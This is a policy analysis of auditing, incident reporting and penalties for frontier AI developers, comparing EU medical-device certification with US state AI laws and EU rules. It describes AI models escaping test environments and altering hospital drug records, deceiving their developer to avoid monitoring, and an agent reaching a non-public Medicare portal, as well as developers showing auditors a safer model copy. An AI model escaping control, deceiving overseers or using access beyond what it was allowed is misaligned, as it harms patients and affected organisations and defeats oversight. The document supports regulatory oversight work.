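Europe has relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s, and the scandal over breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows what an auditor can miss. Before a company could sell breast implants in the EU, it needed a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government had designated to check products. The manufacturer chose and paid the notified body. PIP, a French company, chose TÜV Rheinland in Germany, whose certificate was valid throughout the EU.

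TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's design documents and its quality system, meaning its procedures for making and testing implants. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. According to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice, it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants during that period.

The design documents described an approved medical silicone. PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that staff hid the evidence before inspectors came. The purchase records were harder to disguise. If a factory buys enough approved silicone for 20,000 implants and sells 80,000, it must have filled the rest with something else. (These figures are invented, but an auditor could have made the comparison with PIP's real ones.)

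French officials found the industrial silicone at the factory in March 2010, after reports that unusually many implants were rupturing. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP's implants. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

The courts found it harder to decide what the certifier owed the patients. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman whose implants had been removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Under its ruling, national law determines when a careless certifier must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2020 it accepted in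 another PIP case that a certifier could in principle be liable. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The EU changed both the audits and the way governments choose certifiers. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that certifiers visit manufacturers unannounced at least every three years. It also introduced joint assessments, in which officials from the Commission and other countries help examine a certifier, so that one lenient government can't decide alone. A 2017 regulation, which applied from May 2021, made every certifier (or "notified body") apply again under stricter rules. It also legally requires certifiers to visit each manufacturer unannounced and test samples at least once every five years, though the Commission had recommended more frequent visits.

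The stricter process left too few certifiers. Only about 20 had been designated under the new regulation when it began to apply. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. American officials could face the same shortage if they set a high standard for verification organisations and a short deadline for developers.

An AI developer could deceive its auditor much as PIP did. Northmere could give Corvane a copy of its model with a stronger safety filter than the one customers use. Corvane should therefore take the model, without warning, from the servers that customers use, and check Northmere's computing logs against the tests it claims to have run. The FRONTIER Act would give Corvane access to systems and records "upon request", but doesn't mention unannounced visits. The Under Secretary could add them when writing the minimum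 requirements for assessments.

The bill would also settle in advance the question that European courts argued over. People injured in a catastrophe could sue a licensed organisation only for wilful misconduct, proved by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most firms might refuse to risk being sued over a billion-dollar disaster. But the bill sets no fine for an organisation that lies in its report, so the main deterrent is the threat of losing its licence. A better compromise would be to let victims sue for negligence, with damages capped at a fixed sum that the organisation must insure.

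### How auditor shopping works

A company shops for an auditor when it looks for the one most likely to approve it. Suppose Northmere's safeguards are poor and there are five auditors, each with a 20% chance of missing the problem. If an official picks one at random, Northmere has a 20% chance of passing. If Northmere can drop an auditor that is about to fail it and try the next, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, even when all five auditors are honest. If some are known to be lenient, Northmere can start with one of those.

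When several states recognise auditors and each accepts the others' approvals, every developer can choose an auditor from the most lenient state's list. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested Europe's version of this arrangement for medical devices before it was reformed in 2017. They invented a hip implant similar to one that its maker had recalled as dangerous, and in 2012 reported that they had found certifiers willing to approve it.

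Without such an agreement, an auditor that loses its place on one authority's list can still work under another. If California removed Corvane for checking its own work, Illinois could still accept it because Illinois keeps no list. Even within California, there is a separate route for accounting firms, which may follow their own profession's standards on AI audits. If the Government Operations Agency finds that a firm has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board.

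### Four remedies

If a developer is assigned an auditor, it cannot shop for a lenient one. Anthropic's June framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases". It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. They worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59%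 did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited also cut pollution.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much assignment achieved by itself. A smoke reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about catastrophic risk. Still, the incentive was the same one AI auditors would have. The main obstacle to assignment is the short supply of auditors. If only three organisations had licences, and one advised Northmere on security while another employed its former safety chief, the authority could assign only the third.

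Making Northmere change auditors every three years is a weaker safeguard. It stops the two from growing too friendly, but Northmere could choose another lenient auditor each time. New auditors also need months to learn how a company works, and may miss more in their first year. European device rules generally limit the lead auditor to three consecutive years with a manufacturer, so the auditing organisation keeps its knowledge of the company while the person in charge changes.

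An auditor that goes easy on its clients risks being caught if the authority repeats some of its assessments. Suppose Corvane earns an extra $3 million for each lenient assessment, and would lose a licence worth $20 million in future profits if caught. If the authority repeats 10% of assessments and a repeat exposes leniency 80% of the time, Corvane's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × $20 million, or $1.6 million, so leniency is still profitable. The authority would have to repeat about 19% of assessments to make it unprofitable. With six developers each assessed twice a year, that means repeating three of the twelve assessments.

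The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the bill doesn't require a different organisation to do it, so Corvane could confirm its own work. Government testers could do some of these repeat assessments, which would also give officials the practice they otherwise lose.

A shared list of withdrawn licences would cost little, and if Corvane lost its licence in California, the list would stop it from carrying on unnoticed in Illinois. The list should include auditors that gave up a licence while under investigation, since American hospitals showed how easily a resignation can hide a problem. It should also name the people responsible, because they could otherwise open a new firm. It would not help authorities find auditors whose misconduct none of them has detected.

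Authorities could also keep a list of audits that developers started and then abandoned. European medical device rules already forbid a manufacturer to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and require it to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. If a developer had to register each audit when it signed the contract, its next auditor could find the previous one and ask why that audit had ended.

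## Policing registered companies when several authorities can act

An auditor that visits Northmere once or twice a year will usually hear of an accident only after it has happened, so the authorities depend heavily on the company's own reports. Suppose the hospital incident occurs in March 2027, when Northmere's research model escapes its test environment in Austin and alters drug records at hospitals in New York and Lyon. A wrong dose seriously harms one patient in each city. Northmere developed the research model from one it sells in Europe, and the European Commission's guidelines generally treat such versions as the same model.

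### From the first alarm to the last deadline

The model escapes at 2 a.m. on Tuesday 9 March, and the New York nurse gives the wrong dose at 9 a.m. At 3 p.m. a Northmere engineer notices strange traffic between the test servers and the hospital. She has no sign that anyone is hurt, so the state reporting deadlines have probably not started, but she should save the logs.

At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the New York hospital phones to say that someone altered its records and a patient is seriously ill. The times match the engineer's logs, which also show the connection to Lyon. Northmere now has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, which triggers a 72-hour deadline in New York and another in Illinois. Other patients' records may still be wrong, so all three state laws also require the company to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Northmere calls the police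 and the health regulator at noon.

Northmere files its reports in New York and Illinois at 4 p.m. on Friday 12 March, 54 hours after the hospital's call. It had until 10 a.m. on Saturday, because the laws set the deadline in hours, with no exception for weekends. The European report is due on Monday 15 March and the Californian one on Thursday 25 March.

| Place | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report | Where officials may send it |
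|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours | DIGIT | Other governmental entities |
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Illinois | Learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and attorney general | Same list as California |
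| All three states, for imminent danger | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No separate rule |
| EU, under the code of practice | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | EU and national authorities; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |

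The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, which Northmere has signed, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Northmere's model broke into two hospitals' systems, so the five-day limit probably applies.

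The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) doesn't define "discovering", so Northmere could claim that it discovered the incident only when it finished investigating in April. New York's second starting point is meant to prevent this, and the National Law Review advises companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation. But New York's statute joins its two starting points with "or", so a company might argue that the later one applies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids the problem by keeping only the reasonable-belief test. None of these deadlines starts running while a company is unaware of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time to report.

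Illinois also sends the report straight to the attorney general. California's law doesn't expressly let its officials send a report to New York, since "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own. DIGIT can share with California but doesn't have to. If Northmere reported the incident only to California, DIGIT might never learn of it from another government.

The first report will contain mistakes, because Northmere has had only two days to investigate. All three states let a developer amend its report later, but none requires it to. The European code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. DIGIT could adopt something similar without new legislation, because the New York State Senate's text lets it consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information".

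### Incidents that only some authorities hear about

The three states define a critical safety incident as the same four kinds of event, and the definition is narrower than the name suggests. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but "catastrophic" means an event involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

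The EU defines a serious incident mainly by the harm, including harm that a model causes indirectly. The table applies both definitions to four invented events. In the first three, Northmere sells the model in all four places.

| Event | New York | California | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights, and nobody is hurt | No | No | No | Yes, under the code |
| The model gives a user fatal medical advice without escaping anyone's control | No | No | No | Yes |
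| The model deceives Northmere to avoid monitoring, which shows a much higher catastrophic risk, but nobody is hurt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A model that Northmere uses only in Texas escapes and slightly injures a Texan | Probably not | Probably | Probably | No |

The last row differs because New York's Act applies only to models with some connection to the state. California's Act has no such limit, so it may apply outside the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois limits its registration duty to models in the state but sets no such limit on incident reports. A company might still challenge California's or Illinois's power over an accident in Texas.

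California's whistleblower rules use a wider definition. It also covers thefts of weights that result in property damage, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. An engineer whose job is to prevent such thefts may therefore qualify for protection when she reports a danger, even though Northmere wouldn't have to report the theft itself.

The states' narrow definitions spare officials thousands of reports about bad answers. But a report of a theft is most useful to an authority before anyone uses the stolen model to hurt people. New York and Illinois could require a short notice of any theft of frontier model weights without making companies report every faulty answer.

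### Evidence and a lead investigator

By Friday evening several authorities can investigate Northmere, but none of the three state laws requires it to keep its logs after an incident. Companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to preserve evidence, but an official should still send Northmere a written preservation request on the first day, because engineers may retrain the model or routine deletion may erase the records of what it did. The request should cover the exact version of the weights, the instructions the model received, the network records and staff messages about the incident. The hospitals should keep their own copies, which Northmere can't alter.

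A request for "everything" would be hard to carry out. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was using about 7,000 graphics processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Officials could instead ask Northmere to preserve all records for the week of the escape and then choose which to read.

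No law names a lead authority for this case. New York is the obvious choice among the states because the American patient is there. Its attorney general could send Northmere one list of questions on behalf of the other states and share the answers, while DIGIT's engineers examined the model. Suppose four authorities each have 40 questions, 30 of which are the same for all four. Northmere would answer 70 questions instead of 160. The agreement should let each state keep its power to sue, so that the others can continue the case if the lead authority loses interest.

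American authorities have settled jointly with a company before. In 2019 the credit bureau Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle cases that two federal agencies, 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico had brought over a data breach. Equifax negotiated one package, and the states still received their own penalties. Including the European Commission in a joint settlement would be harder because it works under different secrecy rules. It could exchange confidential files with New York only under an agreement that protected the files.

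Deference to federal rules can prevent some duplicate work earlier, at the reporting stage. California and Illinois, like New York, can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California's and Illinois's laws don't require one, so officials there might learn less than before. Illinois is stricter and accepts a federal rule only if it requires equivalent outside audits. A developer that follows such a rule counts as complying with the whole Illinois Act. No federal law yet imposes such duties on frontier developers.

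The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would go further. It would treat a developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements as meeting the bill's own publication duties. The developer would then avoid liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. Accepting EU paperwork would spare developers some work, but the liability protection would make it harder for victims to recover damages and has little to do with avoiding duplication.

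### Do the penalties add up?

Suppose Northmere had hidden the incident instead of reporting it.

| Place | Maximum penalty for a large developer | Who can seek or impose it | Power in the same law to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, in court | None |
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | None |
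| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, in court | None |
| EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Commission can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Each state could seek $1 million for the missing report, or $3 million in all. Northmere has revenue of $8 billion a year, so it takes in that much in about three hours and 17 minutes. If it had also falsely told the public that none of its models had ever escaped, each state could seek a second penalty. The total would rise to $10 million if courts treated the false statement as a later violation, but the statutes have no rule for counting violations. The EU's maximum penalty would be $240 million.

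New York's legislature originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster notes, then cut them by 90%. Suppose Northmere thinks there is a 50% chance that the states will discover what it hid. Its expected state fine is then at most $1.5 million, while pausing its products for one day after reporting could cost about $22 million in revenue. The expected European fine of up to $120 million is enough to change that calculation. Patients could also sue Northmere, and customers might leave, but the state fines add little to its reasons to be honest.

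Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure. All three states require Quillon to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers. An attorney general who wanted to punish Quillon for hiding an incident would have to find another law that it had broken.

Private citizens can't sue for violations of the New York and Illinois Acts. California's law doesn't expressly ban such suits, but only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties in the table. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says covered employees in California can sue over retaliation, ask for a court order and recover their legal fees.

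The American penalties do add up. All three state laws make their duties cumulative with those under other laws, and none requires a court to subtract fines paid elsewhere. The constitutional rule against double jeopardy generally doesn't stop two states from punishing the same act. Northmere would also have broken a separate duty in each state by informing neither New York nor Illinois.

EU law has more protection against double punishment. When national authorities set fines under the AI Act, they must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that two authorities may punish the same conduct if clear rules allow it, the authorities coordinate, and the total punishment is proportionate. But no rule requires the Commission to reduce a fine because the company has already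 paid one in New York.

The states' fines are so low that duplicate fines are a small problem for now. If legislatures raise them, an authority could deduct what a company has already paid for the same conduct. If the Commission set a fine of $100 million and Northmere had already paid the states $3 million, Northmere would owe another $97 million. A rule that one settlement ended every case would be much worse, because it would let companies shop for a regulator after the offence. Northmere could settle with the most lenient authority for $1 million and owe the others nothing.

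### How Australia learned about the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a non-public statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The way the Australian government found out shows that the American reporting laws would do little to help a foreign victim.

The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the company emailed the government at a public address on 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on the day in August. A 72-hour deadline, counted from discovery, would have required notice at least a week earlier. A 15-day deadline would have required earlier notice only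 if OpenAI learned of the breach before 26 August.

Australia had no general law requiring AI developers to report such incidents. Its breach laws mostly put the duty to report on the organisation whose data or systems are exposed, and that organisation didn't know about the breach. California's SB 53 was in force, but it probably didn't apply either, because nobody was hurt and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell California's emergency office, which has no express power to inform a foreign government.

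A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that staff had also treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts instead of calling ministers. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. He described the company's notices as "voluntary actions" and said OpenAI would support compulsory disclosure.

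The hearing's only explanation for the delay came from OpenAI, as did the claim that the agent reached no personal health records. The government was still reviewing the breach and considering whether it broke Australian law. But Kwon's admission about the email is more credible because it was against the company's interest. The admission also means that Australia couldn't have relied on its own security staff to catch what OpenAI failed to report.

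OpenAI has since shown that it can act faster. Kwon told the committee that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, though it did so under intense public pressure, which may not last. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, so the problem extends well beyond Australia.

A reporting law could require the developer to notify its own regulator, the affected organisation and a named office in that organisation's country. The notice should go out within 72 hours, even if the facts are incomplete. Governments would need to publish an address that someone monitors at all hours, and companies would have to use it.

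Even a familiar reporting channel can fail. In 2025, an outage at the Australian phone company Optus stopped some emergency calls and was linked to three deaths. SBS News' *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says* reports that companies had been told several times not to use that address for notifications. DITRDCSA's *Opening Statement*, from the federal communications department, says Optus first told the department that the outage might have affected up to ten calls. Having a second authority helped, because the department learned the full impact from the communications regulator, about 25 hours after Optus's first notice.

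### What registration adds

A register gives officials in New York three people at Northmere to call on the first morning of an incident. That may save hours, but it wouldn't have helped in Australia, where the company had to find a contact in government. Smaller developers don't register, so DIGIT will have no contacts on file for Quillon if a hospital reports that the company's model has escaped.

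Registration also makes it harder for a company to deny that the law covers it. By filing, Northmere effectively accepts that it is a large frontier developer operating in New York, though the Act covers it whether or not it files. Registration doesn't solve the problem of a developer with no American office, because New York's form asks for contacts who can answer questions but not for an agent who must accept legal papers. The EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the Union.

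A false filing is easier for officials to prove than a safety failure. If Northmere had hidden an owner, DIGIT could compare the company's statement with the investor's records and would not have to show that anyone ran an experiment carelessly. The daily fine is small, but proof that the company had lied about its ownership would also give investigators a reason to doubt its account of the incident.

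Illinois will have a similar register. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither state's law requires officials to add an incident or a court penalty to a company's entry. DIGIT and the Illinois agency could each publish final penalties beside the company's name and send them to the other. Otherwise, Northmere's public entries could stay the same from February to April.

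Neither register gives officials anything to suspend. DIGIT can't keep the escaped model offline during the investigation, make Northmere accept an inspector, or limit the company's sales until it repairs its test environment. It also has no express power to cancel a truthful disclosure statement on the grounds that the company behaved dangerously. The attorney general could ask a court for an order under other state laws, but would have to build a case first. The Commerce Department might act sooner if export controls applied, and the Commission could order changes in Europe. A legislature could give DIGIT a brief emergency power to suspend a single model, subject to a judge's review, without turning the whole register into a licensing system.

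### SB 53's first year

California's law has been in force since January 2026 and is the only one of the three state laws with an enforcement record. By early December, the state's attorney general had announced no lawsuit or penalty under it. The best-known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

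SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so OpenAI broke the law if the Midas Project was right. If OpenAI's reading was right, it broke no promise, though the framework was unclear about an important safeguard. The attorney general could settle the question by asking for the test results and the framework's drafting history, but the public doesn't know whether he has asked for them.

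The lack of announced cases is weak evidence that companies are complying. Investigations can take more than a year, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the state. The break-in injured nobody, so it may not have met the definition of a reportable incident unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much higher catastrophic risk.

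From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar one on employees' complaints. If the first report shows no incidents and the second shows twenty complaints, officials would have good reason to ask whether companies are reading the definition of an incident too narrowly. The emergency office could make its totals more useful by adding how many days passed between each incident and its discovery, and between its discovery and the company's report.
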